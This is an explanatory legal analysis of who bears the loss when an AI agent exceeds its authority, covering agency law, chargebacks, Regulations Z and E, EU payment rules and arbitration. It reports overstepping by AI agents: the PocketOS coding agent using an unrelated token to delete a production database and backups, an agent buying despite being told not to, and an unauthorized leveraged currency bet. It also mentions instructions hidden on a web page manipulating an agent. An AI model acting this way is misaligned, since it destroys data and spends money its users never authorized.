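# Resolving disputes over what an AI agent was authorized to do

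## What is disputed when an AI agent is said to have exceeded its authority

An AI agent is a program that takes a task in ordinary language and carries it out through other companies' systems. It can place an order, send a message, sign a form or delete a file, whereas a chatbot would only suggest doing so. When a user objects that nobody allowed what the agent did, someone has to establish what the user had authorized, and who bears the loss if the agent went beyond that. Agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, has long dealt with such disputes about human agents.

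Suppose an office manager tells an agent to "reorder the usual toner" under a $500 limit for office supplies. The usual cartridge costs $180 and is out of stock. The agent buys a compatible one for $260 from a merchant the company has never used, adds $45 for overnight delivery, and charges the $305 total to the company card. The manager disputes the charge. An article on AI shopping agents by the law firm FBT Gibbons discusses a very similar reorder.

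Four parties have a stake. The user, which agency law calls the principal, is the firm, and the manager speaks for it. The provider is the company that runs the agent. The merchant is the counterparty, and the bank that issued the card is an intermediary between the merchant and the firm. The merchant can point to an order, a payment and a delivery. The provider can point out that $305 is less than $500, and the bank has a valid card on file. The manager can accept all of this and still deny that "the usual toner" covered that cartridge, from that seller, at that speed.

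### The legal terms

The standard American definitions come from the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of case law, although no legislature enacted them.

An agent has *actual authority* when, at the time it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. This authority is *express* if the principal's words directly cover the act, such as buying the usual cartridge for $180. It is *implied* if the act is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, reproduces this rule. For example, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's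 account. Paying ordinary postage on the usual cartridge seems to be implied in the same way, but it is harder to say whether the agent has authority to buy a different cartridge from a different shop.

Under the same rule, an ambiguous phrase has the meaning the agent knows the principal intends. If the agent does not know, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. If the manager had once returned a compatible cartridge with a complaint, and the agent had access to the complaint, "usual" has a known meaning that excludes the purchase. If the firm's last six orders were for four different brands, the manager's case is much weaker.

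Whether an instruction can reasonably be read to cover an action is a matter of degree. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) imagines an assistant who gets five dollars to fetch a cup of coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the employer's account. The machine makes coffee, but the assistant probably had no authority to buy it. The book also reprints *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska*, a 2009 Nebraska Supreme Court case. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, with her consent. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission forms, including an optional agreement to take any dispute to arbitration. The court held that she had authorized him to sign what admission required but not the optional agreement, so that agreement did not bind her. Similarly, a decision-maker could accept the substitute in the toner order as a sensible way to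 keep the printer running and still regard the $45 for overnight delivery as an extra that nobody asked for.

*Apparent authority* protects the merchant. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Both doctrines require a reasonable belief, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's. Apparent authority is a separate ground, although FBT Gibbons at one point calls it a subset of actual authority, and it matters most when actual authority is missing. A supplier that had filled the agent's orders for a year, and had received the firm's payment each time, would have a strong case for apparent authority. The new merchant has an order, a working card and perhaps a credential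 from the provider, and would have to trace its confidence in these to the firm's own conduct. In *Koricic* the nursing home failed on this point, because an agent's own acts cannot create apparent authority and the mother had done nothing to suggest that her son could sign away her right to sue.

In *ratification*, a principal affirms an earlier act, which then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority", according to the definition quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018). If the manager reads the invoice, sees the brand, the seller and the delivery fee, and puts the cartridge in the printer without complaint, the firm has probably ratified the purchase. The dispute is usually about what the principal knew. The legal scholar DeMott writes in *Ratification* that the principal must know all material facts, and that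 keeping the benefit of an act is consistent with consent to it, though a principal may answer that it was unaware of the details. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* instruction, a model text for federal juries, is worded more strictly and requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". A manager who installed the cartridge before seeing the price can fairly argue that doing so did not ratify the purchase.

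These doctrines determine whether the firm owes the merchant and whether it has a claim against the agent. If the agent had actual authority, the firm owes the $305 and has no claim against anyone. If the agent had only apparent authority, the firm still owes the merchant, but the agent has breached its duty, listed by the American Law Institute, to act only within its actual authority. If the agent had neither and the firm did not ratify the transaction, the firm will usually owe nothing and the merchant bears the loss. A firm could pursue a human agent who overstepped, but not a program, and the provider therefore becomes part of the dispute, because a program, as Kleinberger (2011) states, cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

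### Identity, permission, authority and intent

When a person buys toner on a website, the same person logs in, chooses, clicks and pays. The click is good enough evidence of who acted, what the site let them do, what the firm had authorized and what the buyer wanted, so nobody has a reason to ask these four questions separately. FBT Gibbons argues that the answers no longer line up when an agent is involved, and that much of the coming confusion will arise from treating the answer to one as the answer to another.

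*Identity* is who acted, including which account, which agent and whose card. Nobody contests it in the toner case. *Permission* is what the technical system let the agent do. Here, the $500 limit and the stored card let it buy. *Authority* is what the user's words and conduct allowed. *Intent* is what the user wanted, whether or not they said so.

Permission and authority are the easiest pair to confuse, because a setting in a menu looks like a decision by the user. The $500 limit covers only how much the agent may spend. It doesn't settle whether the agent may change brands, try an unfamiliar merchant, sign up for a subscription or pay for speed. Permission also tends to last longer than the instruction that prompted it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes the access token, a piece of data that a program presents to a service to get in. A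 token the user approved weeks ago may still allow checkout today, even though today's instruction is only to search. The retailer receives a usable token and completes the sale, unable to see the restriction, which stays with the provider.

An agent's authority can differ from what the user intends, and the difference can hurt the user. Suppose the manager cannot stand compatible cartridges but has never told anyone. That preference does not narrow the agent's authority, because the legal test depends on what the principal communicated or what the agent otherwise knew. An agent can also lack authority to do something the principal would welcome. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who reads in a trade magazine that shop owners like their assistants to bring them coffee, then buys the boss a coffee and bills the boss for it. The boss may be delighted, but the assistant probably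 still lacked actual authority, because the belief came from the magazine and not from the boss.

### Four kinds of dispute

FBT Gibbons notes that a complaint about an agent's purchase may reach the merchant as a fraud claim or a chargeback (the reversal of a card payment), and that merchants' fraud systems look for stolen credentials and unfamiliar devices. The toner order would pass those checks. Since the complaint does not identify the type of failure, sorting complaints by what went wrong is helpful because each type depends on different facts.

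**Whoever acted had been given no authority.** A thief gets hold of the agent's login and uses it to send $305 of toner to another address. The deciding facts concern control: who held the login, how they got it, which device placed the order and where the goods went. This type of loss can also occur without an AI agent. TechRadar reported in November 2026 that attackers had stolen customers' keys through a flaw in the systems of Railway, a cloud hosting company, and that the stolen keys had been used to run up roughly $740,000 of AI usage. The keys worked, but the customers had given the attackers no authority. A careless victim can still be liable. Under a rule of estoppel in the American Law Institute's text, a person who carelessly leads a third party to believe that a deal is on that person's account can be liable if the third party justifiably relies on that belief and suffers a loss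 as a result.

**The agent broke a limit that the user had stated.** In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and tells it not to buy, but the agent buys one. The user and the provider have little to interpret, but they must establish the exact wording of the instruction, whether it was still in force at the moment of purchase, and what the agent then did. This is difficult because the evidence is split among three parties. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate without showing that the charge came from that task. Even if the user proves that the agent broke the limit, the retailer may still win, because it never saw the limit and may claim that the agent had apparent authority.

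**The agent kept to every stated limit but did something the user did not intend.** The toner order is an example. Disputes of this kind are the hardest to decide because both sides can accept the same records. "Usual" might mean the last cartridge the firm bought, the one it buys most often, the brand it prefers, or whatever its approved vendor stocks. The provider can argue that a task given without detailed directions carries some discretion over the details, which the *Koricic* court accepted as a general rule. The manager can answer that discretion over how to reorder a product does not include replacing it. A decision-maker would want to know the order history, any earlier messages about brands or vendors, whether the agent could have asked first, and how much toner was left in the building. The overnight fee is much easier to defend if the printer was about to stop.

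The agent's design is also evidence. FBT Gibbons attributes the drift from instruction to outcome to ordinary product choices, such as ranking the fastest seller above the cheapest, treating two cartridges as equivalent substitutes, or inferring from one past rush order that a customer is always in a hurry. If the $45 came from such an inference, the manager's words contributed very little to it.

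**The user approved one thing and the agent carried out another.** In a variant of the case, the manager's phone displays the $180 cartridge from the regular supplier and the manager taps "approve", but the order that goes through is for the $260 cartridge from the new merchant. This dispute depends on what the screen displayed, what the agent submitted, and whether anything tied the approval to that exact content, not on what "usual" meant. The mismatch can also arise earlier, when software converts the user's request into rules. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request and have the user approve the structured version before the agent starts, so that an investigator can later compare the two.

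### The PocketOS deletion

The same issues arise outside shopping. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, Crane, describes what its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did on April 24, 2026. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. In nine seconds, the command deleted a storage volume that held the live production database and its backups.

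Rental customers turned up that Saturday at counters that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as it confirmed to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

No one disputed identity or the token's validity. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the request was authenticated and that Railway's interface accepted it as it would a request from any script. But Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and nobody had asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Crane and Railway publicly disagreed about almost everything else, but they agreed that the credential worked and that no one had authorized this use of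 it.

Press reports treated the incident as a breach of the agent's limits. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote that the agent had ignored instructions against destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The rule that the agent quoted back to Crane is narrower. It forbids destructive *git* commands, and git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so a deletion request to a hosting company is not covered. Even if the deletion did not break the letter of that rule, it was probably unauthorized, because actual authority requires some sign from the principal that it wants the act done, and the absence of a prohibition is not such a sign. The deletion was also not plausibly incidental to the job. The agent later said it had guessed that the volume belonged to staging only and had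 not checked. That account is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns and the conversation in front of them, and may just be appeasing the user.

The two companies disagreed about how far customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers restrict a token to particular operations, so every token gave full control, and that nothing warned him of this when he created one. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions through that interface. Crane blamed Cursor, whose agent used the token, and Railway, whose system accepted it.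 PocketOS had left the token in a file where the agent could find it.

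## How banks, card networks and arbitrators handle such disputes now

The office manager can ask for the $305 back without first resolving any question of agency law. The bank that issued the card takes the complaint, picks a reason from the card network's list, and opens a chargeback. Disputes usually reach a judge or arbitrator only when that process fails or when the agent used a payment method that has no chargebacks.

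### The toner charge as a chargeback

According to *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuing bank generally reimburses the cardholder first. Network rules then let that bank pass the loss to the acquirer, the bank that processes cards for the merchant, and the acquirer takes the money from the merchant. The merchant can win it back with enough evidence that the payment was properly authorized and authenticated.

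The loss from the toner charge can move between the firm, the issuing bank and the merchant, but it never falls on the provider, whose software chose the cartridge. When the charge posts, the firm is out $305 and has a cartridge it may not want. The issuing bank takes on the loss when it credits the firm's account, and the merchant takes it on after the chargeback. The merchant has also lost the cartridge unless the firm sends it back. If the merchant produces good evidence, the loss returns to the issuing bank, which puts the charge back on the firm's account. If the issuing bank and the merchant's bank still disagree, either can ask the card network to rule, but this makes little sense here because the fee can exceed $305.

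The bank's employee has to file the complaint under some category, and none fits well. Visa has long sorted disputes into fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes. In card language, "authorization" means the issuing bank's approval of the charge rather than the customer's, and the bank approved this one.

Visa's fraud code for online purchases, 10.4, is meant for a cardholder who denies taking part in the transaction. The manager did take part by connecting the agent to the card and asking it for toner. The manager can fairly say "I didn't authorize this" about the $260 cartridge, but a bank employee who hears that will probably think the card number was stolen and may cancel the card.

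Code 13.3 covers goods that are defective or not as described, but here the goods that arrived match what the merchant offered. The agent's order didn't match the manager's instruction, which the merchant never saw. It might work better to return the cartridge unopened and dispute the charge only if the merchant refuses a refund due under its policy. That could recover the $260, though probably not the delivery fee.

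The chosen category determines what the merchant has to prove. The merchant responds to a fraud claim by trying to connect the order to the firm, and to a claim that the goods were wrong by producing the product listing and the delivery record. Neither response requires anyone to work out what "the usual toner" meant.

A cardholder who merely dislikes the agent's choice also has a reason to file under whichever dispute category would get the money back. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from another law firm, warns merchants about buyer's remorse presented as a delivery or acceptance complaint. Merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or the loss of their card processing, so a small merchant may refund the toner order without arguing, even if it would have won.

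### The evidence merchants lose

In an ordinary online purchase, the merchant can see the buyer's device, rough location, the pages they viewed and perhaps earlier orders from the same account. Since 2023, Visa has let merchants defeat certain fraud claims by pointing to two older, undisputed purchases on the same card that match the disputed one in at least two details, one of which must be the device or the internet address.

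When an agent shops from its provider's servers, this match fails. The internet address belongs to a data center and may be the same for thousands of customers. The merchant may also have no browsing history to show that the buyer compared two cartridges or opened the returns page. The toner merchant still has the delivery address and account login, but it has no earlier orders from the firm to compare them with.

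Some agents work inside the user's own browser instead, so the device and location look normal. That arguably makes it harder to find out what happened, because these details are the same whether the manager or the agent chose the cartridge.

Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* lists proving that a user authorized a particular payment among the problems that current payment infrastructure is not well suited to solve. DWT expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to use existing tools, such as bot detection, fraud scoring and extra identity checks at checkout, and so to block many agents. Requiring the manager to confirm the order on a phone would produce good evidence, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

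Several companies are building replacements. DWT describes Visa's Trusted Agent Framework, which gives agents credentials that banks can verify during a transaction, and Mastercard's Agent Tokens, which tie a particular agent to a consumer's account. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a system called Web Bot Auth that signals to a website that traffic comes from a known automated source. These all help a merchant tell a recognized agent from an unknown bot. In the toner case they would confirm that the firm's own agent placed the order, which nobody disputes. Signed mandates are meant to go further and record what the user allowed.

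The provider now holds the most useful evidence. According to the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect the instruction's scope, and keep transaction records. Goodwin adds that compliance probably protects a provider from network fines but does not stop a customer from suing it for exceeding the delegated authority. The merchant still has to obtain the provider's records. A large retailer can negotiate access or make the agent platform bear the risk by contract, but a small toner shop has much less leverage.

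### Credit cards under Regulation Z

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade association for American retail banks, notes that card networks chose to offer cardholders zero liability for unauthorized charges, which is more than federal law requires. That protection depends on what counts as unauthorized. For credit cards, the definition is in Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains under the Truth in Lending Act.

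Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use of the card is unauthorized if the person using it lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit from it. The cardholder then owes at most $50. A firm that keeps the cartridge and prints with it has benefited, so it may be unable to claim that the purchase was unauthorized, even if the agent had no authority. State law determines whether authority existed, so a card dispute still depends on agency law.

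The official commentary covers a situation very close to the toner case. If a cardholder gives a card to someone, "such as a family member or coworker", and that person exceeds their authority, the cardholder is liable unless it has already told the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card. If this rule applies to an AI agent, the firm owes the $305, and calling the bank the next morning protects it only against later purchases.

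Courts have reached the same result with human agents. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*, a 1991 federal appeals case, a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for the company's own flights. The pilot also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights, which the company said it had never allowed. The company lost because handing over the card gave the pilot apparent authority. The fuel sellers, like the toner merchant, had no way to tell a permitted purchase from a forbidden one.

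Another passage in the same commentary helps the manager. If a person without authority orders goods over the internet using only the card number and other details from the card, the issuer cannot hold the cardholder liable, because it had no means of identifying who was using the card. Agents usually pay with stored card details in roughly this way. But this passage covers someone who had no authority, whereas the passage about coworkers covers someone who exceeded the authority they had. An agent that the manager sent to buy toner seems to fall under the coworker passage. The internet rule fits much better if the user had told the agent only to search, not to buy.

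Under the U.S. Code, a card issuer that sues to collect must prove either that the use was authorized or that it met the conditions for charging the cardholder the limited amount. This rule helps cardholders in ordinary fraud cases. In *Crestar Bank v. Cheevers*, a bank sued a customer for a balance of $4,231.76 plus interest, and the customer denied making or authorizing most of the charges. The D.C. Court of Appeals ruled for the customer because the bank had not met its burden of proof. The rule would help the toner firm less, because the manager admits connecting the agent to the card and telling it to buy toner, which is most of what the bank needs to prove.

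Only some of these protections cover businesses. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, the rules on unauthorized use apply to cards issued for any purpose, even though Regulation Z generally covers only consumer credit. A business can therefore rely on the $50 limit, unless it has ten or more employee cards from the same issuer and has agreed to different terms with that issuer.

Regulation Z's other remedies are for consumers only. If the manager had sent the agent to buy the same cartridge for a home printer, using a personal card, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* would let the manager complain in writing within 60 days of the statement showing the charge. A "billing error" includes a charge for goods the consumer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. The commentary's examples include goods other than those agreed on, the wrong quantity, late delivery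 and delivery to the wrong place. Complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted do not count as billing errors.

It is unclear what was "agreed" here. The merchant and the agent agreed on the $260 cartridge. The consumer can say the agreement was for the usual cartridge only if the agent's order does not count as the consumer's own agreement, which again depends on whether the agent had authority. A consumer who refuses the package at the door avoids accepting the goods, but the commentary's example of a refusal involves goods that did not match the contract, and this cartridge matched it.

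Consumers still gain a lot from the procedure. They do not have to pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, or contact the merchant first. The issuer has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to finish. After that it cannot take back a credit for the alleged error, even if new evidence shows that there was no error. If a provider takes four months to hand over its agent's logs, the logs will arrive too late to change the result.

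The issuer's investigation is aimed at detecting theft. The commentary suggests that an issuer compare the purchase with the cardholder's past buying, check where the goods went and where the cardholder normally shops, and ask for documents or a signed statement. The toner order was ordinary and went to the firm's own address, so only the new merchant stands out. An investigator could follow all of these suggestions without asking to see the manager's instruction.

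A consumer who has tried in good faith to settle with the merchant can also raise against the card issuer any defense that would work against the merchant. The purchase must usually be for more than $50 and have taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an internet sale took place. The consumer can rely only on claims they already have against the merchant. A merchant that delivered exactly what an agent ordered may have done nothing wrong, and the consumer would then have to argue that there was no contract.

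### Debit cards under Regulation E

A debit card takes money straight from a bank account. Regulation E, which the CFPB maintains under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It therefore covers the home version of the purchase but not one made from the toner firm's account.

The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorized transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition does not include apparent authority, so how things looked to the merchant should not matter. In that respect the rule seems more favorable to the user than Regulation Z. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer furnished the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer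 tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" if a family member or coworker given access exceeds their authority.

Goodwin describes such transfers as presumed authorized, which would let a consumer try to rebut the presumption. The text is stricter because it excludes these transfers from the definition, and a consumer cannot rebut an exclusion.

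Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, but it is hard to find a reading of the rule under which this helps the consumer. If the relevant person is the agent's provider, the consumer furnished the provider with the means of access, so the exclusion applies. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the transfer. And if nobody but the consumer was involved, the transfer is not unauthorized, because the definition requires another person to have initiated it. The consumer's position is better if a criminal manipulated the agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a web page, because another person was then involved and there was arguably fraud. However, the commentary refers to someone who obtained the means of access from the consumer, and the criminal may never have held it.

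A customer might instead claim that the transfer was incorrect. The "errors" for which a bank can be liable under Regulation E include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorized ones, and Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), an Iowa law firm, warns that banks may end up bearing the risk that agents get transactions wrong. A bank would presumably answer that it moved the right amount to the right merchant, and that the mistake happened earlier. That answer seems likely to succeed in the toner case, but less likely to succeed where the bank runs the agent itself.

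Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorized, as it must with credit card charges. The section generally limits the consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50, or up to $500 if the consumer is slow to report a lost card. A consumer who fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement can lose more. These limits don't apply to transfers outside the definition of "unauthorized".

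Lawyers, rather than regulators, are extending these rules about relatives and coworkers to software. The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and had not indicated that they soon would. The association also thinks consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Its members would benefit from that reading, but the CFPB's commentary supports it. In June 2026, Goodwin called the division of losses between customers and banks "sufficiently clear" while acknowledging that the legal framework does not specifically address agent payments.

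Banks seem to treat a purchase by an authorized agent as the customer's responsibility, though the evidence is thin. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-security company Nametag, described this practice in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* The article names American Express as the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI.

### Business transfers and the European rule

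Suppose the agent had paid the toner merchant's invoice by bank transfer. Transfers between businesses in the United States mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that Goodwin says every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a callback. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

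The card rules in Regulation Z make the bank prove authority, or at least the appearance of it. Article 4A largely replaces that question with whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. A judge decides this by considering what the bank knew about the customer, including the usual size and frequency of its payments, and what alternatives the bank had offered.

Article 4A has an exception for customers who can prove that the order came from someone they had not entrusted with payments and who did not get access through a source they controlled. Although a firm whose computers were never breached can use this exception when a hacker sends the order, it can hardly do so when the order comes from its own agent, because it entrusted that agent with payments.

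The firm can give the bank written restrictions beforehand. The bank can hold a customer to an unauthorized order only if it also complied with any written agreement or instruction limiting which orders it may accept. A rule against payments to new suppliers would therefore protect the firm if the bank had been given it in writing, but probably not if it was only in the agent's settings.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank must show that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. A record that someone used the card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day,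 unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the payer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

A European consumer in the manager's position could therefore admit that the agent logged in, as the bank's log shows, but deny agreeing to the purchase. The bank could then produce more evidence, such as a setting in which the consumer let the agent choose substitutes. Or it could argue that giving an agent the login was grossly negligent, since a grossly negligent payer may have to bear the whole loss. Businesses have less protection, because a business customer and its bank can agree that the rule on proof does not apply to them.

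A new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace the directive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but it will apply only after a transition period, so the 2015 rules still govern payments made today. The European Commission's original proposal kept the principle that a recorded use of a payment instrument does not by itself prove authorization.

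### Disputes with no card network behind them

PocketOS had no charge to reverse when its agent deleted the production database. A company in that position has to seek a remedy under its contracts with the provider and the hosting company, before whatever court or arbitrator those contracts name.

The law firm Goodwin considers disputes between a user and a provider the real legal risk in agent payments, because the payment statutes do not resolve them. Common-law principles fill the gap case by case, and the result depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist". In the firm's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every limit the traveler set but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveler can argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition, and the provider can answer that nobody mentioned connection times.

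A contract can settle some of this in advance. Goodwin advises providers to specify the transaction types, amounts, merchants and timing the agent may handle, and how much discretion it has over matters the user left open. It also recommends that the agent pause for confirmation when the merchant is unusual. Under such a contract, the toner agent would have stopped at the new shop, and the manager would have seen the brand, price and delivery fee before paying. Goodwin concedes that asking users to review the merchant's terms before every purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

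If the contract requires arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually without publishing the decision. The arbitrator can hear from the provider's engineers and read the logs, which a bank's dispute department is unlikely to do over $305. But the award binds only the parties to the arbitration. An arbitrator could find that the firm's agent had authority, and a court could then find, in the merchant's case, that it did not. The merchant would go unpaid, and the firm would have no claim against the provider. If the findings were reversed, the firm would gain at the provider's expense.

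The agent may not have been authorized to accept the arbitration clause itself. Many online shops require buyers to agree to arbitrate when they place an order, and here the agent clicked the button. In *Koricic*, the nursing-home case, the arbitration agreement did not bind the mother because it was optional. A toner merchant can argue that its case is different if nobody can order without accepting its terms, because accepting them is then part of buying.

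Someone also has to decide whether the clause binds the firm before arbitration can start. In *Sphere Drake Insurance v. All American Insurance* (2001), an insurer said its agent had exceeded its authority by signing contracts that contained arbitration clauses. The federal appeals court held that a judge had to decide first whether the agent had that authority, because an arbitrator has no power over a party that never agreed to arbitrate. By that reasoning, a dispute over a $305 cartridge could need a court ruling before it reaches the arbitrator.

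Arbitral bodies have considered AI at length, but not necessarily disputes over an agent's authority. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline, for example, is about lawyers and arbitrators using AI in the proceedings. An arbitrator deciding an agent dispute would apply the contract and ordinary law, with little guidance on applying them to AI agents. DWT wrote in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems.

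Small claims court is the more realistic place for a $305 dispute, which is under the limit in every American state. The American Arbitration Association's consumer rules let either side take a small enough claim there, even when the contract calls for arbitration. The hearing is cheap and quick, and the parties often appear without lawyers. The judge will probably see a screenshot of the instruction, an invoice and perhaps an email from the provider's support desk. That may well be enough to decide what "usual" meant to a reasonable reader, but it won't establish why the agent chose overnight delivery.

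Users are in the weakest position when the agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Once a transfer settles on a blockchain, no bank can reverse it, and the merchant has to send a new payment to give a refund. A user who paid by card can get the money back while the dispute is being decided, but a merchant paid in stablecoins keeps the money in the meantime, and the user has to persuade the merchant to return it or sue.

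The user may not have chosen to give up that protection. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that agents may use new payment systems of this kind to cut costs, and that nothing guarantees these systems will offer the same protections as card networks. Its members earn money from cards, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the difference is real. If the agent had paid for the toner in stablecoins to save a few dollars in fees, it would have made another decision the manager never discussed, and that decision would have removed the chargeback. Federal law does not clearly supply the missing protection. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover some accounts of this kind, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

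*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a case with no merchant to complain to. A user tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day, and the agent misreads the instruction, places an unauthorized leveraged bet and loses the money. The researchers whose work the article reports argue that nobody currently has to pay the user back. This overstates the law, since the user could sue the provider for breach of contract or negligence. But a user who does nothing won't be repaid, because no bank or card network has a procedure for returning the money while the parties argue.

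## The view that ordinary agency law can decide

Regulation Z leaves the question of authority to state law, so a judge hearing the toner dispute would eventually have to apply agency law. On one view, the judge should start there, because agency law can settle disputes about AI agents without new rules.

Courts have long settled disputes over employees, brokers and relatives who bought the wrong thing, spent too much or signed papers nobody asked them to sign. The instructions in these disputes were rarely complete. In *Koricic*, the nursing-home case, the judges had no written instruction, only a mother's habit of letting her son sign for her. Users usually type their instructions to an AI agent, so a court may well start with better evidence than it would have about a human assistant.

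The doctrine also treats the firm's dispute with the agent as separate from the merchant's claim against the firm, so a court can find that the agent exceeded its authority and still make the firm pay. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that third parties need this protection because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones.

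### Did the agent have actual authority?

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent's authority depends only on what it reasonably believed when it acted. The manager's annoyance at the invoice is therefore poor evidence of what "the usual toner" meant the day before, and so is the discovery that the compatible cartridge prints well.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. It has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., and the boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the job was urgent, the boss had expressed no preference and FedEx is a common choice.

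The toner order involved the extra cost but no deadline. The manager said nothing about urgency, and the agent could presumably have sent a message. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that a human agent is sometimes required to ask for clarification, and an AI agent can ask with almost no effort. On these facts, the agent probably had no authority to spend the $45. The result would change if the last cartridge had run out that morning and the agent could see the printer's status, or if the office calendar showed a large print job due the next day.

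The cartridge itself is a closer question. "Usual" refers to a particular product, and it is a stretch to read the word as covering a substitute that costs 44 percent more. The provider's best argument is the $500 limit. In the earlier paper *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a principal who allows up to $100 for a delivery that must arrive by 10 a.m. They think an agent who picks a $95 service over a $75 one would probably have authority, partly because the price is under the limit. But that limit applied to a single delivery. The toner firm's limit covered office supplies in general, so it is weak evidence of what the manager would pay for one cartridge. If the manager had typed "get some toner, up to $500," the provider would probably win on the cartridge.

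A broad instruction carries broad authority, and a principal who later regrets it is still bound by the agent's reasonable choices. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, a 1999 federal case about an agent who had authority to recruit and hire workers for a chicken-processing plant in a remote place. The court held that this included authority to deal with the workers' housing and transportation. Workers can't take a job in a remote town without somewhere to live.

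### Does the firm owe the merchant anyway?

If the agent exceeded its actual authority, the court turns to apparent authority. The manager's exact words no longer matter much, because the merchant never saw them. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has the title of vice president of operations, with a business card and purchase order that show it. A seller can rely on these even if the vice president had no actual authority to make the deal.

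The toner firm gave its agent a payment card rather than a title. In *Towers World Airways*, handing over a card was enough to make a company liable for fuel it had told its pilot not to buy. The toner merchant can argue that a working company card and the firm's name and address would lead any seller to believe the buyer was authorized to order one cartridge. This seems right for such an ordinary order. It would not be right for an order of 200 cartridges for a ten-person office, which should make the merchant question the buyer's authority, or for an order that came with a note limiting it to the original brand.

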